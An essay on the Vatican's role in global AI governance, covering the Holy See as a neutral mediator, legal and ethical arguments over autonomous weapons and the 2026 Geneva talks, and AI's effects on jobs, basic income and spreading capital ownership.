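If the great powers distrust each other's proposals, someone else may have to make them. Leo XIV would be the obvious choice if the Vatican alone had no special interest in AI, as Philip Larrey claims, but taken literally that claim is too strong. Mancini, writing for EWTN News, reports that the AI commission the pope approved in May 2026 will also deal with the Church's internal use of the technology. Some Catholics are also building AI to spread the faith. A workshop on "Building and Scaling Catholic AI" drew about half of the participants at a forum in Rome in November 2025, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) article *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI*. A rule that restricted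 religious chatbots, or required them to present all faiths neutrally, would affect the Church directly.

The companies also have contact with the Vatican. Microsoft sent a speaker to the seminar, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the panel with Leo when the pope presented the encyclical. None of this shows that a company has influenced Church teaching, and anyone who wants to regulate an industry should talk to it. But such occasions give the companies prestige and the Vatican an audience.

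Diplomacy is the more serious difficulty. The Holy See recognises Taiwan and has no formal diplomatic relations with Beijing, though the two have a delicate agreement on the appointment of bishops. Zeale, a Catholic news site, reports that the ambassadors to the Holy See from the United States, Taiwan, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan jointly sponsored an AI event in Rome, where OpenAI's George Osborne gave the closing speech. The embassies organised the event, so it was not Vatican policy, but an official in Beijing would still notice which ambassadors sponsored it.

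A Vatican seminar in early 2026 produced a more careful version of Larrey's claim. Nhịp Cầu Tâm Giao's *Vatican hosts seminar on AI and ethics* (2026) says that the Holy See "has no military or commercial objectives" and can therefore help to promote global governance. This version is much easier to defend, and it matters because military and commercial interests drive the AI race. Switzerland, which co-hosts the UN's yearly AI summit in Geneva, is neutral in war but can't make the same claim.

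The Vatican's freedom from those interests is a reason to listen to it and to trust it as a host, but it is not evidence that its proposals would work. The Vatican has had some success as a host. In 1978 Argentina and Chile nearly went to war over islands in the Beagle Channel, and they accepted mediation by John Paul II, which led to a treaty in 1984. Both were Catholic countries with reason to defer to a pope, unlike the main rivals in AI. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) records that the Vatican hosted the Nobel laureates' assembly at Castel Gandolfo in July 2026. The same month Leo promised the Geneva summit the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue", in a message quoted in The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*.

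*Moral Authority in a Technological World*, an article in the Yale Review of International Studies, uses climate change as a model for how such influence works. Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the environment, a few months before governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and the article credits the Vatican with shaping the moral framing of the talks. Governments had already been preparing the agreement for years, however, so it is hard to tell how much the pope added. The agreement also has no penalty for a country that misses its target, and the United States has withdrawn from it twice.

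## AI in weapons and war

Armies would be the hardest part of any worldwide agreement on AI, and the seminar had a separate panel on them, "Governing the Risks of AI as a Weapon". Mary Ellen O'Connell, the Notre Dame law professor who spoke on it, wanted armies to use AI for defence instead of attack, and thought this would help to preserve peace, nature and people's rights. She told Notre Dame Law School afterwards that the idea had met with "new receptivity". The accounts of the seminar do not record whether the academy adopted it in the report. O'Connell had been writing about such weapons for more than ten years, and she explained most of her reasons in that earlier work.

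### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on two functions, choosing a target and attacking it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, call a weapon autonomous if it does both without intervention by a human operator. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, includes even landmines in the category and finds that defensive systems are the most common type so far. Because landmines have no intelligence, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) covers only weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, describes a machine that can roam in search of targets nobody had identified at launch.

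Several steps lie between a drone that a pilot steers all the way and one that hunts alone.

| Who chooses the target | What a person can do after that | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot, who also steers | Break off at any moment | Attack drone with a working radio link |
| A pilot, and then software steers | Nothing, if the enemy jams the link | Attack drone with an automatic final approach |
| Software, while a person watches | Veto the attack, often within seconds | A ship's missile defence in automatic mode |
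| Software | Often nothing | Drone that circles until it detects a radar, then dives at it |

Campaigners want "meaningful human control", and O'Connell adopts computer scientist Noel Sharkey's version of it. Under this standard, the person in charge must understand the full context of each attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, have the power to stop the attack, and have time to think about its significance. O'Connell says this amounts to a ban on autonomous systems. The US Department of Defense requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean anyone has to control the weapon by hand.

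Taken literally, Sharkey's conditions would rule out artillery, because nobody can stop a shell in flight. But a gunner knows roughly where the shell will land. The important factor seems to be how well the person who launches a weapon can foresee what it will hit, which gets harder the longer and further the weapon searches.

### O'Connell's argument

O'Connell starts with the law on when states may use force. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Even then, they may strike only the state responsible, and only as far as defence requires. Governments that favour autonomous weapons mostly discuss how the weapons would behave on the battlefield. O'Connell replies that how they behave there is irrelevant if the resort to force was illegal, and that a machine that chooses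 its own targets could start a war.

She also argues that nobody can predict what a learning system will do. Engineers can't trace how it reaches a decision, so they would discover whom it targets only by seeing whom it kills. In her example, a programmer tells a weapon to attack members of Islamic State and it "learns" to attack protesters in Iran, whom the Iranian government also calls terrorists and keeps under surveillance. Her argument applies to a weapon that keeps learning after launch. But an army can freeze the software beforehand, test it thousands of times, and confine the weapon to a fixed area with ordinary code that the learned part cannot alter. Battlefield conditions may still differ from the tests, and the enemy has a strong incentive to make them differ.

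Even if engineers solved that problem, O'Connell would object that a machine has no conscience. She compares autonomous killing to the slaughter of cattle by robots, and believes that even a badly impaired person who decides to kill shows more respect for the victim's dignity than a machine could. Her claim about respect is hard to accept in the worst cases, and the argument works better as a point about refusing bad orders. American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, and it is not clear how being killed by people showed the victims more respect. But a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed to protect some of the survivors. A machine would not have killed out of rage, but it also would not have refused an order to kill or protected survivors.

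O'Connell argues that these principles belong to natural law, which no government can repeal. In her view, autonomous killing is therefore already illegal, and a treaty would mainly make that clear. A government that recognises only the rules it has agreed to will not accept this. O'Connell is also not confident that states obey the rules they have agreed to. Notre Dame Law School's *The law against war ‘appears to be dead’* takes its title from her verdict on the ban on force. If states ignore that ban, they may well ignore one on a useful weapon. She answers that governments weaken the law further each time they stretch it to fit a new technology.

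O'Connell's practical proposals have varied. In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, a 2014 chapter, she wanted a person to make each lethal decision close to the time of the attack. Before a conference in The Hague, the Kroc Institute (2023) announced that she would also call for weapons programs to learn only from data on "authentic law" about force, peace and human rights. This proposal is hard to reconcile with her view that nobody can predict what such programs learn. Targeting software also learns largely from images, and legal texts would not teach it to recognise an ambulance.

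### Telling defence from offence

O'Connell's proposal at the seminar depends on telling defensive AI from offensive AI. In the law she starts from, "defence" describes the war, so a state that resists an armed attack is defending itself even when it bombs the attacker's airfields. Soldiers also use the word for a task, such as shooting down missiles. Ukraine is fighting a defensive war even when it carries out an offensive task, such as striking an air base inside Russia. A Russian anti-aircraft battery that protects invading troops is performing a defensive task in an offensive war.

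The same force often operates both offensive and defensive weapons. In July 2026 a former US servicemember told the Nobel laureates' assembly, in remarks published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, about being trained on two of the most autonomous American weapons of an earlier time: the Tomahawk, a missile that ships fire at distant targets on land, and Aegis, which protects ships from missiles and aircraft. Defensive systems can also kill civilians. In 1988 the crew of the *USS Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew made the decision themselves, but they had only minutes and relied heavily on the ship's electronic systems.

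O'Connell's objections about conscience and dignity hardly apply to autonomous interceptor drones. Ukraine has used small, cheap interceptors to bring down the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at its cities. These targets have no crew, so software that found and hit them would kill nobody unless wreckage fell on someone or the software mistook a crewed aircraft for a drone. But the same interceptor, with the same explosive, can attack a lorry if engineers train its software on different pictures, and an inspector who looked only at the airframe could not tell which target it was trained to attack.

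A rule about targets would therefore be clearer than one about machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed such a rule in 2021. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, as the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* notes, as well as those that target people, and to limit the rest. An army could then let software shoot down drones but not attack soldiers.

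States can also stretch the idea of defence to cover attacks that AI only predicts. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare* quotes the 2026 encyclical's warning that AI is "transforming defense into threat prediction". A state that strikes because a program forecasts an attack has not yet suffered one, so on O'Connell's reading of the Charter it has no right to strike.

### The laws of war on the Ukrainian front

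Russia's war in Ukraine shows how armies move towards autonomy. Boyd (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War* that both sides use AI to help locate and identify targets, pilot drones and make tactical decisions. One reason is that pilots steer small attack drones remotely through the drone's camera, and the enemy often jams the radio link as the drone nears its target. Engineers have responded with software that tracks the target the pilot picked and flies the drone the rest of the way. If the software also picked the target, the drone would be fully autonomous.

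The law of war requires distinction, which means that an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software can learn to recognise the shape of a tank, but it has far more trouble recognising when a soldier is in either of these conditions.

The share of a drone's attacks that hit civilians also depends on where it flies. Suppose its software correctly flags 99% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones, wherever it is used. On a road near the front where 900 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it would flag about 891 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones. In a town where only 10 of 1,000 are military, it would flag those 10 and about 20 civilian vehicles. If the drone attacked every vehicle it flagged, about two-thirds of its attacks in the town would hit civilians.

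Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A program might estimate how many people are in a building, but no formula determines how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a fuel lorry. A commander could set a limit in advance, but the lorry's military importance can change within an hour, for example if its unit retreats and leaves it behind.

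Under the rule of precaution, attackers must do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If a bus stops beside the lorry after the enemy has jammed the link, the pilot cannot call off the attack. Unlike a shell, the drone could still turn away if its software recognised the bus. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* also suggests that AI may one day spare civilians in the final seconds of an attack. But it warns that armies that use AI to identify hundreds of targets quickly, and rush to strike them, could seriously misjudge the harm to civilians.

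That danger exists even when a person approves every strike. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes software that supports targeting decisions as already part of armed conflict. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover this software, even if the person had very little time to decide.

If an attack breaks these rules, a court needs a person to put on trial. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that the law can't assign responsibility for autonomous weapons because nobody understands or controls them well enough. That argument seems too strong for the jammed drone, whose pilot chose the target. It is more plausible for a weapon that searches a district for hours. Even then, a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will do has arguably been reckless, and the law could punish that decision.

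### The case against a ban

Ukraine is also the best argument against a ban. It faces a larger enemy that jams its radio links and can send hundreds of drones in a night, more than human pilots can easily intercept one by one. If Ukraine obeyed a ban and Russia did not, Ukrainians would die. O'Connell points out that a state that defied the ban would be breaking the law, but this would not protect anyone from its drones. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises a "ban or bust" mentality. A narrower ban would solve part of the problem by letting Ukraine keep autonomous interceptors and drones whose pilots choose the target. Ukraine would still be at a disadvantage if Russia sent out machines to hunt soldiers and Ukraine could not.

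Supporters of the weapons also expect them to be more precise, and machines don't panic or take revenge. The United States told a meeting in Geneva that the technology could reduce the risk to civilians and that states should encourage it. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, accept that possibility and prefer gradually developed codes of conduct to a ban. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, although he still finds something ethically wrong with it. The vehicle example supports his point about restricted settings, since the software did well where there were few civilians.

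But more precise strikes don't guarantee fewer deaths. If autonomous drones halved the civilian harm from each strike but were cheap enough for an army to strike three times as often, total civilian harm would rise by half.

The most difficult objection is that nobody could verify compliance. An army might make a piloted drone autonomous with a software update, then remove the update before inspectors arrived. GIGA wants a treaty to include verification mechanisms. Armies could, for instance, keep tamper-proof records of who approved each strike, and investigators could examine crashed drones. Those methods would catch some violations afterwards, which is much weaker than preventing them.

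Weapons bans can last without inspectors. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies used them widely, and the ban has largely held. But armies had little need of these lasers. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines may be a better guide, because mines are useful to a country that fears invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty.

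### The Holy See and the talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, according to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that kill indiscriminately or cause needless suffering. The Holy See is a full party to the convention. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then its representative in Geneva, said in 2014 that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, qualities that nobody can replace or program. Pope Francis later called for a ban on using these weapons, and the Vatican repeated his call in *Antiqua et Nova*.

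The Holy See's diplomats have continued to press the issue under Leo XIV. In September 2025 the Holy See (2025) warned the Security Council about the rapid integration of AI into both conventional and nuclear weapons. In February 2026 it again asked for a moratorium on developing AI weapons, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). By contrast, Crux describes an American policy of speeding up military AI, including autonomous weapons. Kosloski (2026), in *AI weapons should never be used in war, says Vatican*, reports an agreement that gave the Department of War access to OpenAI's technology.

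A moratorium on development goes further than O'Connell's proposal to redirect AI towards defence. It could stop work on autonomous interceptors as well as on drones that target people, depending on how its drafters defined the weapons.

The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), written before the meeting, said they would consider what could become the basis of a future agreement. An expert group had been working on a draft since 2024. Broadly, the draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and require human judgement and control over the others.

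Most governments wanted binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) counted 130 supporters in May, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 halfway through the conference. The second figure is probably lower because some supporters do not belong to the convention or had not yet spoken. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led an effort to have a treaty negotiated within a year.

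But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the rest. The talks collapsed on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny had reported that the United States also sought to block binding rules. The parties agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

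Supporters could negotiate outside the convention. When it failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and 122 signed it the next year. Discussion of autonomous weapons had already spread from Geneva to New York by 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). The General Assembly there can act by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on the subject.

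Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty made this way, at least at first. The treaty could still make the weapons harder to buy and more embarrassing to use, as the mine treaty did for many years. The Holy See would very likely join early. It was among the first to ratify the 2017 nuclear weapons ban treaty, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed.

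## Work, wages and income when machines do more

The seminar's fourth theme, "AI, Work, and Integral Ecology", covered the problem of workers whose jobs can be done by software. Treaties on weapons or the pace of AI development would not help these workers, but people connected with the academy have suggested several responses. Workers, employers, scientists and governments could manage the change together. Governments could also pay a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, or set up universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in productive assets and an income from the profits.

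Basic capital has the clearest connection with the seminar. In *Pope Leo*, an article from the week of the 2026 encyclical, Gardels writes that the Berggruen Institute's presentation at the seminar was about updating Leo XIII's wish for as many people as possible to become owners. The link with basic income is weaker, and Notre Dame Law School mentions neither scheme in its account of the discussions. But the academy had already considered the idea at a conference in October 2021, where a guaranteed wage, joined to decent work, was a central theme, according to the Levy Institute's *Remembering Pope Francis's Call for a Universal Basic Wage*. A participant in an academy workshop on the risks and opportunities of AI for workers also described it for Brookings, a Washington think tank.

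### A say for workers

According to Fundación Pablo VI, academy member Gustavo Béliz proposes talks that would add universities to the governments, employers and workers who already meet in the International Labour Organization. Universities could help because a company that sells an AI system usually knows much more about what the system can do than a union or a labour ministry does, and independent researchers could test the company's claims.

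The proposal does not say what happens when the parties disagree. Suppose an insurer wants software to settle claims that 200 people now settle. Cooperation could mean that the law requires only consultation, so managers must explain the plan and listen to objections but can then go ahead even if staff still object. It could also mean that the law requires an agreement, which would give staff the power to hold out for retraining, a slower timetable or part of the savings.

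Hollywood's screenwriters won an agreement of this kind in 2023, after a 148-day strike. Under their contract, studios can't require writers to use AI or treat AI text as a reason to cut a writer's credit or pay. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them. Workers would lose much of that leverage once software could do their jobs, because a strike would hurt their employer less, so they have a strong reason to bargain early.

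Seats for workers on company boards seem to achieve less. Germany used to require all its stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but dropped the rule for most companies founded after August 1994. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies founded shortly before and after that date and found that worker directors did not win workers higher pay or a larger share of the profits. Companies with worker directors invested more, and a larger share of their income went to capital. The shareholders' directors can outvote a third of the board, so the result might be different if workers held half the seats.

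### Why work matters apart from the pay

Catholic teaching distinguishes the objective side of work, what people produce, from its subjective side, what working does for the person. Someone who repairs roofs learns a skill, cooperates with others and provides for a family. A machine might produce a better roof, but nobody would develop in those ways by watching it. In section 15 of his 1981 encyclical on work, *Laborem exercens*, John Paul II called the priority of labour over capital a principle of social morality, and wrote that people who work want the results to be of use to themselves and others. Leo XIV has upheld this principle, and ITIF's *The Pope’s AI Encyclical Marks the Triumph of Social Capitalism Over Neoliberalism* (2026) quotes his view that persons have a value that "takes precedence over capital and profit".

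This teaching offers reasons both for and against a basic income. Finn (2012) explains in *Human Work in Catholic Social Thought* that people who can work have a moral obligation to work for what they need, but that everyone has a claim on the basic necessities of life. An unconditional payment satisfies that claim but seems to ignore the obligation. A supporter can answer that the state need not enforce a moral duty to work by letting people go hungry. Leo XIII similarly treated the duty of the rich to give as binding on the conscience but usually not a matter for human law.

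Pope Francis expressed both concerns within a few days in October 2021. On the 14th, he told a business conference in Argentina that subsidies help families survive but that creating jobs helps them thrive. Shortly afterwards, America Magazine reports, he called for a universal basic income and a shorter working day in a message to popular movements, a worldwide group of grassroots activists. He wanted the shorter day so that "more people can have access to the labour market", in the translation by AsiaNews (2021). He therefore saw the payment as a minimum income and still wanted people to have jobs.

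A shorter day may not create those jobs. An employer that needs 400 hours of work a week can hire ten people for 40 hours each. If the full-time week falls to 32 hours, it needs twelve full-time workers and one half-time worker. But if weekly pay stays the same, each hour costs 25% more, which makes software more attractive. A policy meant to soften the effects of automation could therefore speed it up.

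Francis may not have wanted a payment to everyone. When he first raised the idea, in a letter at Easter 2020, a cardinal explained that he meant something narrower than universal basic income, because it covered "only informal workers", such as rubbish collectors without contracts (America Magazine, 2020). In 2021 he still spoke of a basic income "or salary", and a salary is normally pay for work. By 2024 he was linking the idea to AI and automation, and Business Insider reports that he called it "strict justice" as well as compassion. Calling it justice implies that people have a right to the payment, which they would not have if it were only charity.

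A cash payment might still serve the subjective side of work if it allowed people to do better work. A contributor to Georgetown University's Berkley Center argues that basic income would support families and help people see work in a truer way. Caring for an elderly parent, for example, is work in the Catholic sense even though nobody pays for it. In *Video Message of the Holy Father Francis*, Francis (2021) listed care and work among the things the activists use to shape people's dignity. John Arnold, an English bishop, argues in a report by Angelus News that a basic income would leave people less desperate, so fewer would have to accept jobs in slave-like conditions.

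*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley, Lane and Zahra, 2022) directly tested whether cash can replace what people get from a job, in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. The researchers gave some refugees paid work, gave others about the same amount of money without work, and compared both with a third group. Work improved mental well-being much more than cash did, and 66% of those given work were willing to keep working for a while without pay. The refugees had few legal ways to earn and little else to do, so the gap would probably be smaller among people with friends, hobbies and freedom of movement. But a town that had lost its main employer might be more like the camps than a well-off suburb is.

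### How automation moves income from workers to owners

Economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain automation by dividing production into tasks. When a machine can do a task more cheaply than a person, the employer pays the machine's owner instead of a worker, which reduces the demand for labour. But cheaper production also lowers prices, so customers buy more, and companies need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Over time, people also invent new tasks. Wages fall if automation removes more demand for labour than lower prices and new tasks add. This is most likely when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, because the worker loses the task and the savings are too small to create much new demand.

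Suppose a country's yearly income is 100, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of capital as profits, interest and rent. AI then takes over many tasks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Wages** | 60 | 40 |
| **Capital income** | 40 | 80 |
| **Total output** | 100 | 120 |

The country is richer by 20, but workers are poorer by 20 and owners are richer by 40. Labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to a third. Owners could compensate the workers in full and still be 20 better off than before, so scarcity did not cause the workers' loss.

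If every family owned an equal part of the capital, each would gain twice as much in capital income as it lost in wages. But Gardels notes in *How Pope Leo XIV Can Address Distributive Justice* that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all equities. If they owned the same share of all capital, they would receive about 37 of the extra 40 in capital income. The true figure would be lower, because many other families own a house or have some claim on a pension fund.

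Wages can rise even when workers' share of output falls. If AI doubled output from 100 to 200 and workers received a third of it, their total wages would rise from 60 to about 67. The earlier example is pessimistic because it assumes that AI replaces people quickly but makes the economy only 20% larger. Inequality would increase in both cases, but workers as a group would be able to buy less than before only in the pessimistic one.

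### The evidence on jobs so far

The strongest sign of harm concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering millions of workers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed employment from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, until July 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The number of software developers of that age fell by nearly 20% from its peak. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall. The losses were mostly in jobs where people used AI to replace tasks rather than help with them.

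Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back. To account for this, the researchers compared jobs that were more and less exposed to AI within the same company. They also found a similar pattern when they left out technology companies. These results make AI a plausible cause, but they don't rule out causes that affect particular occupations across companies, such as a surplus of computer science graduates.

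*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on their users' earnings or hours in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that included programmers, accountants and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the researchers could rule out an average change of more than 1% in earnings or hours. The data ended in 2024. Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, so strict employment law probably does not explain the result.

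Broader measures also showed little change. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings, found that the mix of American jobs changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared than it had in the early years of the internet, and that part of the change had begun before ChatGPT. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than 80% said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms in the previous three years. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI, but tentative evidence that employers were hiring fewer young ones.

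These results are compatible because workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force, so a large fall in their employment barely changes a national average. Companies also find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, and someone who never got a first job does not appear in any firm's redundancy figures. The evidence supports the claim that AI has made certain careers harder to start, but not the claim that it has caused mass unemployment.

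These studies are weak evidence about the future because they all measured the effects of systems less capable than those of late 2026. Employment figures alone also would not reveal the shift in the example above, because if everyone kept a job at lower pay, labour's share would fall with no one unemployed.

### What basic income trials have found

The largest trial is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly has paid about 23,000 people. Banerjee, Faye, Krueger, Niehaus and Suri (2023) reported the early results. They randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. Every adult in 44 villages was to get about $0.75 a day for 12 years, and every adult in another 80 was to get the same amount for two years. In 71 villages, adults got a single payment worth about the same as the two-year payments, and the remaining 100 villages got nothing. After about two years, people who received money were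 not working less overall, though many had moved from jobs on other people's farms to businesses of their own.

Larger payments in a rich country had a different effect. OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation that Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. In the first results, published in 2024, Vivalt and colleagues found that those on the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less and earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find noticeably better jobs. This is some evidence against the hope that people with a guaranteed income will hold out for better work, though the cut in hours was small and Bishop Arnold was thinking of people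 much closer to destitution.

In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people. In the second year they worked about six days more than people on ordinary unemployment benefit, and they were more satisfied with their lives. The government changed the rules for the comparison group halfway through, so part of the difference may have another cause. Recipients could keep the money when they found a job, whereas ordinary benefits shrink as earnings rise, which may be why the payment did not discourage them from working.

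No trial has tested a permanent payment to a whole country. In the Kenyan and American trials, the money came from outside, so participants did not pay higher taxes to fund it. The main objection to a national payment is the taxes it would require. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, and paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of current federal spending. The net cost would be much smaller, since a well-paid worker might receive $12,000 a year and pay $12,000 more in tax. Tax rates would still have to rise, and higher rates could discourage work even if the payment itself did not.

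If AI did cause severe job losses, the objection about laziness would matter less, because the economy would need fewer workers, but the objection about power would become more serious. Leo XIII defended unions because workers could achieve things together that they could not achieve alone, and their strongest means of pressure was to strike. People who live on a government payment have no labour to withhold. They can vote, but a government that no longer depended on their labour or the taxes on their wages would have less reason to listen to them.

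A payment to everyone also does little for the people who lose most. Suppose the wages of 60 in the earlier example went to 30 workers, who earned 2 each. When total wages fall to 40, 10 workers lose their jobs and the other 20 still earn 2 each. If the government raises 20 and divides it equally among all 30, each gets about 0.67. Those who kept their jobs now have 2.67, while those who lost them have a third of their old wage. Paying the whole 20 to the 10 who lost their jobs would replace their wages in full, but it would penalise anyone who found new work. Governments could combine a small universal payment with more generous temporary help for people who lose their jobs.

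### Gardels's case for spreading ownership

Gardels wants "to spread the equity around" so that people own part of the capital before it produces income. He calls this "pre-distribution", as opposed to redistributing income through taxes. He thinks the digital economy separates growth from employment, so people who live on wages will fall further behind those who "own the robots". In support, he cites the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the hedge fund investor Ray Dalio, who rarely agree on policy, and James Manyika, a Google executive who wants more people to receive income from capital.

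Gardels takes his religious argument from *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII wrote that wider ownership would narrow the gap between "vast wealth and sheer poverty" and make the classes less hostile. Gardels argues that a share in the companies that profit from AI could do today what a piece of land did in 1891. The comparison is only partly valid. Leo XIII expected workers to become owners by saving part of a sufficient wage. If wages fall, they can no longer do this, and someone else must provide their first stake. A small farm also gave its owner work and some independence from employers, whereas a share in an index fund provides only money.

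Gardels believes that Leo XIV has endorsed the idea. In the encyclical passages Gardels quotes, the pope calls for growth that is "inclusive from the outset" and rejects the view that politicians should intervene only after the economy has produced wealth. This supports acting early, but the pope also calls redistribution through taxes necessary. The passages do not mention public funds or shares for everyone, and a government could follow them by improving schools or strengthening unions instead.

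Gardels's practical examples are small. California puts between $500 and $1,500 into a college account for each low-income first-grader in its public schools. In a related plan, a family that deposits $5,000 for a newborn and then $100 a month could have nearly $54,000 by college age, but about half would be its own deposits. He also cites a Republican bill to open investment accounts for American children. A revised version, passed in 2025, gives $1,000 to each child born from 2025 to 2028 and lets families and others add up to $5,000 a year.

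If the investments grow by 7% a year, the $1,000 will be worth about $3,400 after 18 years. A child whose parents add the full $5,000 every year will have about $173,000, or 50 times as much. Accounts like these would widen the gap in wealth unless the government made much larger deposits for children whose families can't save. Gardels considers the accounts' appeal to both parties a strength, but that appeal may depend on how little they cost.

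A single large payment can still be more useful than the same money in small instalments. In Kenya, villagers who got a single payment started more businesses and earned more from them than those who got monthly payments for two years. Villagers on a twelve-year schedule of monthly payments did about as well as those who got the single payment, partly because many of them pooled their money in savings clubs that paid a large sum to each member in turn.

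But people who can sell their stake may lose it. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many were short of cash and sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of investors ended up controlling the most valuable firms. A common fund avoids this because it pays people an income without giving them shares they could sell.

### A public fund compared with a tax

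In the earlier example, capital income rises to 80. A public fund that owned a quarter of the capital would receive 20 a year, as much as workers had lost. A 25% tax on all capital income would also raise 20. The public would see no difference between the fund and the tax in the first year, but they differ in other ways.

| | Fund that owns a quarter of capital | 25% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|
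| **Who owns the capital** | The public owns a quarter | Private owners keep all of it |
| **If capital income falls from 80 to 60** | It receives 15, and its assets lose value | It raises 15, and the government has no assets to lose |
| **If companies move abroad** | It keeps its shares and their profits | It may lose the revenue |
| **How a government can end it** | Sell the assets, or spend the income on something else | Change the rate by ordinary law |

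The fund's largest problem is acquiring the capital. If investors expect a return of 5%, assets that earn 80 a year are worth 1,600, and a quarter of them costs 400, more than three years of the country's output. A government that borrowed the money at 5% would pay 20 a year in interest, which is all that its share would earn. If it had bought the same quarter before automation, when capital earned 40, it would have paid only 200. Interest would then take 10 of the 20, and the public would keep the other 10. So a fund that pays full price is useful mainly if it buys before other investors realise how profitable AI will be and share prices rise.

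A government could also require companies to give the fund new shares for free. Private owners would lose 20 a year, just as they would under the tax, and either policy could discourage them from investing. Given his views on property, Leo XIII would probably have objected to the compulsory transfer, and perhaps to the tax as well.

Sweden tried a version of this. In the 1970s, trade union economists proposed that large companies issue shares, in proportion to their profits, to funds run by workers. Owners fought the plan, and parliament passed a much weaker one that, from 1984, used taxes on profits and payrolls to buy shares. A new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election. Owning assets did not protect the funds, because few people felt the funds belonged to them and nobody received a cheque.

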